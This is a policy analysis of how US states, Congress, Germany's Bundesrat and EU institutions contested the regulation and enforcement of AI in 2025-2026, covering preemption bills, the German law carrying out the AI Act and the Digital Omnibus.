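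On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Executive orders direct federal agencies and cannot repeal state laws, so this one worked indirectly. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains, it told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off part of the federal broadband money for any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous", a condition much like the one the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws this way.

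States have nevertheless changed course under federal pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. Butler's organisation complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The state may also have had other reasons for the change.

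The White House's influence is easier to trace in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a law that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the senate, although a committee of the lower house had approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for many reasons, but his dispute with a Republican White House did not stop him from winning.

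### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws which "impose undue burdens". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that Blackburn, who had stopped the ban the year before, had her own preemption bill. The bill was broadly consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking those of the states, because it combined preemption with rules on child safety and copies of people's voices. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the bill would override state law only where state law conflicts with it.

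The House draft followed on 4 June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to freeze state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. Besides the three frontier laws, the freeze would have displaced a Californian law on summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

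In return, developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars would have had federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists them:

- publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than a billion dollars in property damage;
- disclose, before releasing a model, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it;
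- let licensed independent auditors check their compliance every six months, with full access to staff, records and systems;
- pay up to a million dollars a day for each violation.

This would have gone beyond the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, because an auditor's finding could have led to a fine. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards. But the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

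Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, and the rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 9(b) of the act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are central to the state frontier laws. It would leave other state rules in place, such as protections for minors.

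A Senate draft of September 2026 would go much further by letting the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes the draft based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks between Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. It would also legally require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

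If Congress passed such a law, the United States would gain a veto over frontier releases, which no law in California or New York provides, but states would lose their own AI laws. Senators could shape the veto when they wrote the law. Federal officials would then decide on each model without a vote by the Senate or any state.

The elections of November 2026 changed the bargaining. Democrats won the House and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If, for example, the federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. Most cases will be harder to compare,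 and someone would have to decide whether a law that requires faster reports but fewer audits is more protective.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Even if Trahan proceeds without him, the Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate in the new Senate. President Trump could also veto the bill. In 2025 the opponents of preemption needed a simple majority to protect state laws. From January 2027 the 44 Republican senators could use the filibuster to block a federal bill that lets stricter state laws survive.

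### The case for one national rule and the states' reply

Companies that sell an AI service nationwide would rather follow one law than 50. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, pointed to state online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they may keep to do so. States might also define AI products differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that such conflicts hurt small firms most and could make some services withdraw from certain states.

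The volume of legislation gives his complaint some support. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and passed 131, according to a CCIA count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035. That estimate is much less persuasive, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

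The all-affected principle also provides a democratic argument for a national rule. California has 11.5 per cent of the US population. If a company adopts California's safety rules everywhere because running two systems would cost too much, Californian legislators have in effect made policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for them but are represented in Congress. This argument is strongest against a state law that forces a product to change. It is fairly weak against a duty to publish a safety plan, because people in Ohio can read the plan and lose nothing by it.

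The states reply that Congress wants to override their laws without having shown that it can pass good ones. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can copy. He objects even to a temporary freeze, because three years is a long time in AI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, so a state that discovered a new danger during the freeze might be unable to act while many generations of models were released. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the House draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling.

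State lawmakers also doubt that rules on developing a model can be cleanly separated from rules on using it. In June 2026, 203 of them, from 42 states, wrote that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Their worry is reasonable. A rule on what a chatbot may tell a child governs use, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply, which is part of development. The House draft protected state rules on use, and courts would have had to decide whether such a rule qualified.

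Both sides leave room for the federal and state governments to share the work. Fiefia would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard. Schruers said that preemption was not an objective in itself and that he wanted a harmonised approach. The compliance argument is weaker for frontier laws than for most others. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms above the House draft's revenue threshold, and companies of that size can afford to file a few different safety reports.

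### The Senate and the data-centre energy bill

In September 2026 the Senate blocked a proposed federal rule, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which responded to the fear that households would pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need. It would have required state utility regulators to consider making large electricity users pay for the upgrades built to serve them. The House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September, as KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reports. Two weeks later the Senate vote to advance it was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 votes it needed.

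All 43 opponents were Democrats. They objected that regulators would have to consider the standard but could then ignore it, and they preferred a bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of the upgrades. They also had an electoral motive, as the sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) notes that Democrats knew a success could help him. Republican leaders had put the bill among the last votes before the campaign, also for electoral reasons. Four Democrats voted for the bill, including both senators from Georgia, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

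This defeat resulted from the 60-vote threshold, which the sponsors of the AI ban had avoided by using a budget bill. Small states were again not the cause. Six of the 43 votes came from California, New York and Illinois, which together have 72 million people, nearly twice as many as the 21 smallest states.

When the Senate struck the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, the laws that California and other states had passed continued to protect people there. But there was no federal protection to fall back on when it blocked the energy bill. States and towns kept their powers over data-centre sites, and utility regulators could still make data centres pay for the upgrades. Where regulators chose not to, households got nothing from either party's bill.

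## Germany's Bundesrat and the law carrying out the EU AI Act

When the US Senate considered a ban on state AI laws, governors and attorneys general could only lobby senators. German state governments have votes of their own because they make up the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the 16 states in federal legislation. When the Bundesrat considered the law carrying out the European Union's AI Act in Germany in 2026, it asked the federal government to take over much of the states' enforcement work rather than defending the states' powers. The federal government refused.

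### How the Bundesrat works

Each state government sends some of its ministers to the Bundesrat and can replace them at any time. Voters elect the state parliament, which chooses the head of the state government, but they don't elect Bundesrat members directly. A state's number of votes depends on its population, and it must cast them all the same way.

| Population of the state | Votes per state | Number of states | Total votes |
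|---|---|---|---|
| More than 7 million | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| More than 6 million, up to 7 million | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 million to 6 million | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Less than 2 million | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A decision needs 35 of the 69 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Coalition governments whose parties disagree usually abstain. Small states have more votes per person than large ones, but the imbalance is smaller than in the US Senate. Bremen has about 0.7 million people and three votes, while North Rhine-Westphalia has about 18 million people and six. A resident of Bremen therefore counts for about 13 times as much as a resident of North Rhine-Westphalia, compared with about 67 times for a resident of Wyoming relative to a Californian in the Senate.

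The Bundesrat's power depends on the kind of law. It can veto laws that need its consent, which the constitution lists. These include constitutional amendments and certain laws that affect the states' finances or administration. For all other laws it has only a suspensive veto, meaning that it can object but the Bundestag (the elected first chamber) can override the objection. Before objecting, the Bundesrat must call the mediation committee, in which 16 members from each chamber look for a compromise. The Bundestag can normally override an objection with a majority of all its members, but if two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes support the objection, the Bundestag needs two thirds as well.

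The Bundesrat could only object to the AI law; its consent was not required. A law that needs the Bundesrat's consent opens by stating that the Bundestag passed it with that consent. The opening of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), mentions only the Bundestag.

### What the law covers

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country has to name the authorities that enforce it. They carry out market surveillance, which means checking AI systems that are on sale or in use and acting against those that break the rules. The main part of the German law, known as the KI-MIG, divides this work as follows:

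- The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecoms and energy networks, is responsible unless the law names someone else.
- Authorities that already check products such as medical devices and toys also check the AI in them. Many of these are state authorities.
- BaFin, the federal financial regulator, covers AI directly connected with the regulated business of the firms it supervises.
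- State authorities cover AI that state and local public bodies use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

None of these authorities supervises frontier models as such. The AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission, which carries it out through its AI Office in Brussels. The Bundesrat could therefore influence who checks a diagnostic program in a Hamburg clinic or a search tool in a Bavarian police station, but it had no say over whether OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra in Germany.

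### How long the Bundesrat took

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The federal cabinet approves the bill |
| 13 February | The bill reaches the Bundesrat |
| 9 March | The bill reaches the Bundestag |
| 27 March | The Bundesrat adopts its opinion |
| 1 April | The federal government replies |
| 11 June | The Bundestag passes an amended bill |
| 10 July | The Bundesrat decides not to call the mediation committee |
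| 28 July | The law appears in the gazette |

The Bundesrat had the federal government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), for 42 days before giving its opinion. Another 29 days passed between the Bundestag's vote and the Bundesrat's final decision. These two periods made up 71 of the 149 days (48 per cent) from the cabinet's approval to 10 July.

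This overstates the delay, because the two chambers worked in parallel for part of the time. The Bundesregierung put the bill before the Bundestag on 9 March, 18 days before the Bundesrat gave its opinion. Without those 18 days, the Bundesrat accounts for 53 days, or 36 per cent. Those 53 days still include about a week in June before the Bundesrat had the final text.

The constitution sets short deadlines for both stages, normally six weeks for an opinion and three weeks to call the mediation committee. The Bundesrat used the whole six weeks in spring. The larger delay came earlier, as the German cabinet approved its bill more than six months after the 2 August 2025 deadline for EU countries to name their authorities. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records the Greens' complaint in the digital committee about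 the late start.

Working in parallel put the states at a disadvantage, because the Bundestag held its first debate on 20 March and its expert hearing on 23 March, too early for either to take the Bundesrat's opinion into account. The ten experts at the hearing came from business associations, research, consumer and civil-society groups and federal agencies, and none represented a state government.

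### The request for central enforcement

The states made their main request before there was a bill. On 17 October 2025 the Bundesrat passed a resolution asking for the AI Act to be enforced, in principle, at EU or federal level. In December the heads of the state governments and the chancellor agreed to pool technically demanding enforcement work and named the AI Act as a suitable case. The cabinet's February bill nevertheless left much of the work with the states.

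Such a resolution does not bind the federal government, which took 157 days to answer. In its reply of 23 March, the Bundesregierung (2026) confirmed that it had not followed the request on AI in products. It was more open to moving enforcement to the EU, which it said was worth considering case by case.

Four days later, the Bundesrat (2026) made 18 numbered points in its opinion on the bill. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well, which would have relieved the state authorities that check those products. It argued that AI is complicated and specialists are scarce. If every state built its own team, the teams would compete for the same people and might interpret the same rule differently.

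The federal government answered within five days. It argued that nobody can judge an AI system's risk separately from the product that contains it, so the authority that already knows medical devices should also check the AI in them, and manufacturers should not have to deal with two authorities. The affected industries had widely asked for this, according to the Bundesregierung (2026).

The government had serious doubts that the constitution allowed a federal agency to supervise AI use by the states' own public bodies, because German states have a statehood of their own. The constitution also restricts mixed administration, in which federal and state authorities share a decision. The Bundesnetzagentur could therefore advise a state authority but not decide for it.

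To get round this problem, the Bundesrat had proposed letting each state sign a treaty handing the supervision of its public bodies to the federal government. Signing would be voluntary, so the states would keep their independence. The government promised only to examine the idea.

### What the states got

The federal government accepted none of the Bundesrat's 18 points as proposed. It agreed to examine two of the amendments and, more generally, ways to centralise the work. The table shows what happened to the most important requests in the final law.

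| Request of the Bundesrat | Government's answer | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| The Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI in products | Refused | Existing product authorities do it, including those of the states |
| States may transfer supervision of their public bodies by treaty | Under examination | No such clause |
| One state's check of shared tax software counts for all states | Under examination | No such clause |
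| States receive an express right to run test environments | Refused as unnecessary | Other competent authorities may run them, as in the bill |
| Federal rules on test environments need the Bundesrat's consent | Refused | The ministry can issue them without consent |
| The federal advice centre helps states build up expertise | Refused as superfluous | The centre also offers training and guidance on checks |

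The test environments, called *Reallabore*, let companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. The government rejected the states' wording on these, but the states kept what they wanted because the bill already allowed competent authorities other than the Bundesnetzagentur to set them up. The government said it would welcome state test environments, but that the states would have to pay for them.

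The Bundesrat came closest to getting what it wanted on help with expertise. The government had argued that its planned advice centre at the Bundesnetzagentur would already support state authorities. In June the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, still gave the centre the task of offering training and general guidance. They also added a provision to the law allowing a joint federal and state committee on AI, in which the authorities can coordinate their work. Neither change moves any enforcement to the federal level.

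It is uncertain how much of this the Bundesrat caused. The SPD said the joint committee was a response to problems found in a trial run with authorities and companies. The authorities in the trial may well have shared the state governments' worries, but the Bundestag could have made the change without the Bundesrat's opinion.

On the day it passed the law, the Bundestag (2026) also adopted a resolution calling for uniform market surveillance in Germany and continued efforts towards a single contact point, within the limits of the federal system. The Bundestag thus endorsed part of the states' aim, although the law left out their main request.

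### The committee's recommendation and the decision of 10 July

In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), dated 26 June, the digital committee recommended calling the mediation committee to seek a fundamental revision of the law. It repeated the warnings about scattered responsibilities and duplicated staff, and asked for a full examination of every constitutional route to central enforcement. Besides a treaty, it suggested using an article of the constitution that lets the federal government create new federal authorities in fields where it can legislate.

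Two weeks later the full chamber decided against mediation. The decision of the Bundesrat (2026) is one sentence long and includes no reasons or vote count. It ended the chamber's part in the law, because the Bundesrat can object only after going through mediation.

Differences in how votes are cast may partly explain why the committee and the full chamber reached different results. Each state has one vote in the committees, so nine states make a majority. In the full chamber a majority requires 35 votes, and the nine states with the fewest votes have only 32 between them. Committee members also tend to speak for the ministry responsible for the subject, while the whole state government decides how to vote in the full chamber. A digital minister might want mediation while the head of the same government prefers to avoid a dispute with the federal government.

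The states also had little to gain from mediation, because the governing parties had a majority in the Bundestag and could probably have overridden an objection. Germany was already almost a year late in naming its authorities, and a long mediation would have left companies without a clear contact for even longer. These motives are plausible, but the published decision doesn't support any one of them over the others.

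If this had been a consent law, the government would have needed the same 35 votes to pass it, and a treaty clause might have been a small concession to make in return. As it was, the government could refuse or postpone nearly every request and face a delay of only a few weeks.

### Lower costs or better protection

A chamber of states rarely asks for the states to have less work. The Bundesrat may have done so because it represents the states' administrations, which wanted to save money and staff, or because it judged that central enforcement would be better for the states' residents.

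The Bundesrat wanted product supervision moved to the Bundesnetzagentur partly to keep the states' expenses low. It also asked the federal government to pay for the new duties and to give the states an extra year before they had to supervise their own public bodies. The government refused both requests and replied that, under the constitution, each level of government pays for its own tasks.

The government estimated that the law would cost the states and municipalities a modest 33.1 million euros a year, or about 40 cents per resident, plus a one-off 28,000 euros. The Bundesrat called the one-off figure unrealistic and said that the states had not had enough time to make reliable estimates. The government replied that the states it had surveyed carried out 76.5 per cent of all state market surveillance. This does not answer the complaint, because even a large sample gives a poor estimate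 if the states surveyed don't yet know what the work will involve.

The states may have worried more about finding staff than about money. A state can find two million euros a year more easily than a team able to examine a medical AI system, especially if fifteen other states are looking for the same people. This concern fits both explanations, because a shortage of specialists makes work harder for an administration and could also let a faulty system harm a patient before anyone notices.

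Some of the Bundesrat's other requests did concern protection. It doubted whether the planned chamber for sensitive uses of AI, such as policing, migration and elections, would be independent enough to satisfy EU law, and it wanted data-protection authorities involved. The law gives the chamber's three seats to the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, but forbids them to take instructions.

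On the same day, the Bundesrat (2026) defended consumers and workers in its opinion on the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal to simplify the AI Act. It objected to weakening companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. It also asked for a guarantee that testing high-risk systems in real conditions would not reduce employees' rights.

But the Bundesrat did not connect these concerns with centralisation. In the same opinion it asked the EU to delete the rule that has existing product authorities supervise AI in products, citing efficiency, bureaucracy, cost and expertise. It even appealed to subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can do well themselves, to argue that each country should be free to organise its own supervision. For Germany, that would have meant freedom to centralise supervision.

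The Bundesrat praised the federal government for carrying out the AI Act with as few additional rules as possible. It argued that the police already face enough oversight and that wider exemptions for them would be compatible with the act. It also opposed giving AI supervisors direct access to tax data. Withholding that access would protect taxpayers' privacy but make the tax offices' AI harder to inspect. If protecting residents had been the Bundesrat's main aim, one would expect it to have asked for more inspections or stronger powers.

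The request for test environments also suggests that the states weren't only trying to save money, since they wanted an express right to run these even though they would bear the cost. They wanted to give up the duty to police AI but keep the chance to help local companies develop it. This is understandable, because thorough inspections mostly bring a state government complaints, while new companies bring jobs and tax revenue.

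Under the law, a state authority supervises the AI used by that state's own police, schools and offices, and nobody can fine a public body for breaking the AI Act. A federal supervisor would be further removed from the people it had to check, which is a strong argument from the residents' side, but the Bundesrat hardly used it. When it complained that the law left the states to regulate themselves, its objection was that they would lack enough support. On balance, the evidence suggests an administration trying to shed a difficult task more than a chamber acting for its residents, although residents would also have gained from more expert supervision.

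### Regional governments and regional publics

Senators in the United States had to consider parents, musicians and broadband customers who could vote them out. A minister in the Bundesrat answers first to the state cabinet, which decides how the state votes. The cabinet answers to the state parliament, and voters judge it mainly on schools, policing and the local economy. They are unlikely to choose a state government for its views on market surveillance. This still meets Lagerspetz's requirement for representation, because the people represented authorise those who speak for them, although indirectly.

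Opposition parties have no say in a state's block vote, even if nearly half the state voted for them. Cities and municipalities have no say either, although the cost estimate includes them and their offices will use the AI that the states must supervise. If a large majority in one city wanted strict limits on police AI and its state government wanted looser ones, only the state government's view would reach the Bundesrat.

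Residents also find it hard to learn how their state government voted. The Bundesrat normally votes by a show of hands and establishes only whether there is a majority. Some states publish their votes, but the chamber's own decision of 10 July does not show which states wanted to continue the dispute.

Government officials can promote their interests through the Bundesrat more easily than residents can. The Bundesrat's December 2025 resolution, which called for a review of EU AI regulation, is consistent with this. In its reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) reported that it had pressed in Brussels to exempt security authorities from the AI Office's supervision. It had also supported dropping the AI Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, because it considered the assessment under data-protection law sufficient. State ministries that run police forces would welcome the exemptions,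 but people whom a police system wrongly identifies might not.

Under the new law, anyone affected can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without going through the Bundesrat. The agency must forward the complaint to the responsible state authority and tell the person which one it is. The federal government must also evaluate the division of work within 18 months, by about the end of January 2028, and consult some of the authorities involved. It must present the results to the Bundestag, but the law doesn't require it to report to the Bundesrat.

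## Member states and regions in the European Union's AI rules

The German states argued over who would enforce the EU's AI Act in Germany. National governments have more influence over the act itself because they vote on EU laws in the Council, where enough of them can block a change. Once a law is in force, they can only advise the European Commission on what to do about a frontier model. Regions and cities have an advisory committee, which gave its opinion on the EU's main AI law of 2026 on the same day negotiators reached a deal.

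### Voting in the Council

One minister from each of the 27 member states sits in the Council, which resembles the Bundesrat more than the US Senate because governments hold the votes. The Commission proposes laws, and both the Council and the directly elected European Parliament must pass them.

The Council passes AI laws by qualified majority. At least 55 per cent of the member states, meaning 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Opponents can block a law with 13 states, or with fewer states if they contain more than 35 per cent of the population. The EU treaties require at least four states for a block by population. The table uses Eurostat's population figures for January 2025, rounded.

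| States voting against | Number of states | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 2 | 34% | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | No, because a block by population needs four states |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 4 | 47% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 10% | Yes, because only 14 states are left to vote in favour |

The four-state condition prevents the three largest countries from blocking a law by themselves. The other 24 can outvote them, despite having only 53 per cent of the population. The three can easily meet the condition, though, because they need only one more country, even one as small as Malta, which has about one in every 800 EU residents.

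The 13 smallest states have an even smaller share of the population than the 21 US states whose senators could sustain a filibuster. As in the Senate, this is a theoretical minimum, because small states don't necessarily vote together. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, has little reason to vote with Slovakia on AI. The population threshold also prevents small states from passing anything without large ones. Some proposals for a world AI body are among those that copy this compromise between representing states equally and representing people equally.

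A state may send a regional minister to the Council, as Belgium and Germany sometimes do. That minister still casts one vote for the whole country, so a Flemish minister cannot vote for Flanders alone.

### Who supervises frontier models

Each state also has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently. The Board does not weight votes by population, and it cannot give orders to companies.

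The Commission alone holds that power over frontier models, acting through its AI Office. The act's strictest rules on general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission to release such a model, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the AI Office may hear of it during training.

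On 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains these provisions in the act's text, with that year's changes marked.

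The Commission thus has a veto over the availability of frontier models in the EU. The veto works mainly after a model's release, so it comes too late if the weights have been published.

### How a case against a model could begin

A national market surveillance authority, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs this help for its own work. For example, if the authority is investigating a medical product built on a frontier model and the developer refuses to explain how the model works, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. However, it cannot order the model itself off the market under these rules.

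The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects, can act more directly by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may use its powers to look into the alert but doesn't have to, and it must inform the AI Board before using them.

Citizens have the longest route to action on a model. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which would then have to persuade the Commission to act on the underlying model. Only companies that build their own products on a model have a formal right under the act to complain to the AI Office about it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 changes,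 the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the model, such as a developer's own chatbot, except in listed cases left to national authorities. A complaint about such a chatbot should therefore reach the AI Office sooner.

However the case begins, the later steps are much the same:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first.
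2. If the answers are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it consults the AI Board and evaluates the model. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The AI Office may discuss remedies with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
4. Otherwise the Commission can require the developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
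5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission makes the final decision, subject to court review. Almost every step is optional for the Commission, and the act sets no deadline for the whole process. A government that wanted a model withdrawn could sue the Commission for failing to act, but would struggle to show that the Commission had a duty to withdraw it. Member states therefore have a consultative role, although each can start the process.

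The Commission has one member from each state, who may not take instructions from their government. The members answer to the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Parliament is unlikely to do this over one AI model, but it can question the responsible commissioner in public, which makes the Commission more accountable to EU residents than OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is.

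National authorities also keep their powers under other laws. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. A single state can evidently act quickly under privacy law, but it has much less power under that law if the danger is a model's ability to break into computers and the company has handled personal data correctly.

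### The Committee of the Regions

The European Committee of the Regions has 329 members, all local or regional politicians who must hold an elected office or answer to an elected assembly. National governments propose the members and the Council appoints them for five years, but members may not take instructions.

Germany has 24 members on the European Committee of the Regions, according to the Hessische Staatskanzlei's *Bericht aus Brüssel* (2026), and Malta has five. A resident of Malta therefore counts for about 30 times as much as a resident of Germany, which makes the committee more malapportioned than the Bundesrat but less so than the US Senate. Germany's states fill 21 of its seats and its municipalities fill three, so German cities have a small presence on the committee, unlike in the Bundesrat.

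The European Committee of the Regions can only advise. Other EU institutions must consult it on laws in certain fields, such as transport, the environment and regional funding. The AI laws rest mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the single market and does not require consulting the committee. In February 2026, the secretariat of the Council of the EU recommended in *Optional consultation of the Committee of the Regions* (2026) that the committee be consulted anyway about changes to the AI Act, since it had given an opinion on the original, and the regions were heard on those changes.

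The same legal detail prevents the committee from using its strongest power, which is to ask the Court of Justice to annul a law that breaches subsidiarity by leaving too little to lower levels of government. The committee can do this only if the treaty required the institutions to consult it on that law. The treaty did not require this for the AI Act or the 2026 changes, so the committee cannot bring such a case against either.

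### What the regions asked for

In November 2024 the committee adopted *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in the public sector*, an opinion it wrote on its own initiative. It wanted an approach that maximised AI's benefits "rather than focusing exclusively on risk prevention". It asked for guidance on the AI Act for local governments, as well as training and an exchange programme modelled on Erasmus+ for officials. It also invited cities to consult residents on AI through town hall meetings and citizens' advisory boards.

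The AI Act was already law by then, so the opinion could influence only how others applied it. The committee's factsheet, *Dirbtinio intelekto keliami iššūkiai ir galimybės viešajame sektoriuje*, lists the opinion's impact as a presentation to a Council working party in January 2025 and a joint event with the Commission that May. It mentions no change to a law or guideline, which the committee would probably have included if the opinion had led to one.

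In December 2025, the European Committee of the Regions issued an opinion on the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for more computing power, data and skills. The Committee asked for a part in choosing sites for large AI computing centres and called for language models owned in the EU (European Committee of the Regions, 2026, Official Journal version). Its press release, *Place-based funding and investment needed to put regions at forefront of AI*, also called for a single AI fund for regional and local authorities.

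Some passages of that opinion come closer to frontier risk. The committee recommended spreading out computing centres to make them less vulnerable to attack, and wanted the EU to promptly review the AI Act's exemption for security uses. It also asked for public contracts that give the buyer audit rights and information about how a model was trained. The request about contracts is useful because a region cannot stop a release but can refuse to buy a model whose developer won't accept an inspection, and many regions buying on the same terms would together be a large customer.

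City networks influenced this opinion. Living-in.EU's *The Committee of the Regions has adopted its opinion* compares the adopted text with what Living-in.EU and Eurocities, another network, had requested, and finds that it includes their points on funding, legal guidance and test environments. The committee had more trouble getting its own requests into EU law.

In May 2026 the European Committee of the Regions considered the changes to the AI Act and the EU's data strategy. According to its *Regions and cities call for clearer EU digital rules*, it again asked for a dedicated AI fund, and for standard templates, model contracts and training. It warned that high compliance costs could strengthen the largest technology companies and leave public authorities dependent on them. Pehr Granfalk, the Swedish municipal councillor who drafted the committee's opinion, wanted the EU to "innovate more"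 and regulate proportionately.

All three opinions deal mainly with adopting AI and paying for it, and hardly at all with whether a company should release a dangerous model. This is partly explained by a survey the committee cited in December, in which local and regional representatives reported in 86 per cent of responses that AI was used only by individual employees, in certain departments or in small trials. A town with no AI specialist needs a template contract more urgently than a view on GPT-6 Astra. But hospitals and water companies, many of which belong to regions or municipalities, would be among the first to suffer if such a model made cyberattacks easier.

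The committee has demanded more power on other subjects than on AI. The Brussels Times' *EU regions warn against centralisation risks in post-2027 cohesion funding reforms* reports that, for the EU's next long-term budget, it wanted legally binding guarantees that governments would consult regions, and a right for regions to alert the Commission to overly centralised spending plans. On AI, the December opinion asked for "greater and more systematic cooperation" with the Commission and a larger part in monitoring, requests that would be much easier to grant and then neglect. A similar right for regions to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model would fit the AI Act, which already lets the scientific panel issue such alerts.

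### How fast the Digital Omnibus became law

The regions' May opinion was on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes to the act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Its main purpose was to delay the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

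The process took 250 days, which is fast for the EU. The original AI Act took more than three years, and the Commission drew attention to the speed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). But 250 days is still about nine times as long as the 27 days GPT-6 Astra took to go from first warning to rollout.

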